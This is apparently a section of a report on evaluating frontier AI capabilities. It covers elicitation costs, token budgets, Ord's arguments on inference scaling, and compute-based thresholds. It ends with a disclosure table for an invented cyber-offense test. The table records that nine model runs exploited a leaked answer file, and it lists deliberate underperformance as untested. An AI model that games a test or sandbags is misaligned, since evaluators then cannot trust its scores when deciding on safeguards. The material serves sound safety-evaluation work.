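Thorough elicitation is expensive for outside testers. ARC Prize spent about $17,000 to $50,000 on each effort setting it tested with GPT-6 Astra. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that if research grants don't cover access to the best models, a few well-funded laboratories with close ties to industry could do most of the informative tests, while other researchers would have to use older models or free products. The audit didn't measure how much cost affects the choice of model, so cost is only a plausible explanation for the lag.

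Time can be a bigger obstacle than money. Even with very large token budgets, AISI's capture-the-flag tests would cost only a few thousand dollars per model. METR had about ten days with o1-preview, half the time the Code now suggests, and more money wouldn't have extended its access. Skilled staff also need time to read the runs and fix faults.

A test with a small budget can miss that a model has crossed a threshold and lead its developer to release a dangerous model without the right safeguards. McFadyen and colleagues call tests over a wide range of budgets "costly but necessary". The risk grows as models improve, since newer ones often gain more from large budgets.

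Evaluators can reduce the cost by running a cheap test first to decide whether a thorough one is needed. The Code allows lighter tests during development, though it requires full evaluations before release. Suppose a small-budget version of the 90-task test costs $900, and thorough tests of recent models raised scores by 15 to 30 points. If a new model scores 5%, even a 30-point gain would take it only to 35%, far below the 70% threshold. If it scores 45%, the same gain would take it to 75%, so the team should run the thorough test. The assumed gain has to come from recent models, and the team should occasionally run the thorough test on a low-scoring model to check that the assumption is still large enough.

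### Inference scaling and who can afford the high score

Costs also affect who can use a model's full ability. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers what happens if progress comes less from the computation used in a model's initial training and more from the computation used to run it (inference). He argues that the effects depend on whether companies use the extra inference mainly to serve users or to help train new models.

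Ord expects the first human-level models to have less impact if extra inference compute mainly goes to serving users, because a model that reaches that level only with very expensive runs can't immediately replace large numbers of workers. In that case, he also expects it to matter somewhat less whether companies release a model's weights or keep them secure, presumably because anyone who obtains the weights still has to pay to run the model well. His earlier version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), made the point about weights without "somewhat".

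In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord also predicted unequal access. He recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a poor man drink the same Coke, and argued that this no longer held for AI because OpenAI was introducing a tier that cost ten times as much. Scores for typical and well-funded users could then move further apart, and a single published score would describe fewer people.

A capability that is expensive to use can still be a risk, because a government or a criminal group may be able to pay for it now, and others may be able to pay later. Newer models also often need fewer tokens for the same task, so a high-budget score can give early warning of what a cheaper run might soon achieve.

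Inference scaling also weakens rules based on training compute. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That figure stays the same when a user raises the token budget from 2 million to 50 million, which may let the model do much more. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter raised a different objection, that hundreds of models may soon pass the threshold, and suggested that the Commission consider thresholds based on capability. Those thresholds would depend on how well evaluators elicit the models' capabilities.

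### A filled-in disclosure table

The table below gives the conditions and results for the invented test at the start of this section. It combines items from VERSIO-AI with details that matter for agents. The full prompts, a sample of runs and the scoring code should accompany it.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Model and access | Example-1, version of 2 November 2026, tested through the API before release from 2 to 27 November (20 working days). No access to the raw reasoning. |
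| Purpose | To find out whether the model reaches the developer's threshold of 70% of tasks solved within ten attempts. |
| Tasks | 90 private hacking tasks, plus 30 separate development tasks. |
| Prompt | Goal, constraints and success criteria. No worked examples and no request for step-by-step reasoning. |
| Reasoning effort | High. Max gave no clear gain on the development tasks. |
| Output cap | 64,000 tokens per call. No call reached it. |
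| Scaffold and tools | Plain loop with reasoning kept between calls and compaction. Command line, Python and a decompiler, with no internet access. One other scaffold did no better on the development tasks. |
| Token budget | 50 million per run, including input, reasoning and output. |
| Attempts and feedback | Ten independent runs per task. The model learned when it had found the hidden string, as a real attacker would. |
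| Main results | 54 of 90 tasks solved at least once (60%, standard error 5 points). 378 of 900 runs succeeded (42%). |
| Effect of the budget | 39% of runs had succeeded by 25 million tokens and 42% by 50 million, so the score was still rising. |
| Typical use | 18 of 90 tasks solved (20%) in one attempt, with default effort, safety filters on and 5 million tokens. |
| Spurious failures | 12 of 100 failed runs read by the team. If the sample is representative and every such run had succeeded, the share of successful runs would rise from 42% to about 49%. |
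| Cheating | Nine runs found an answer file left by mistake and count as failures. Counting them as successes would give 43% of runs and leave the 60% unchanged. |
| Cost | $9,000 for the main runs, $5,000 for all other runs, and three people for 20 working days. |
| Not tested | Fine-tuning, deliberate underperformance, and help from a human expert during a run. |
| Claims supported | A typical user can expect about 20% on tasks like these. A skilled user with this budget can solve at least about 60% within ten attempts. |
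| Claim not supported | That the model is below the 70% threshold. With 10 points for chance and 12 for missed elicitation, the total is 82%, so the team advises the developer to apply the extra safeguards. |
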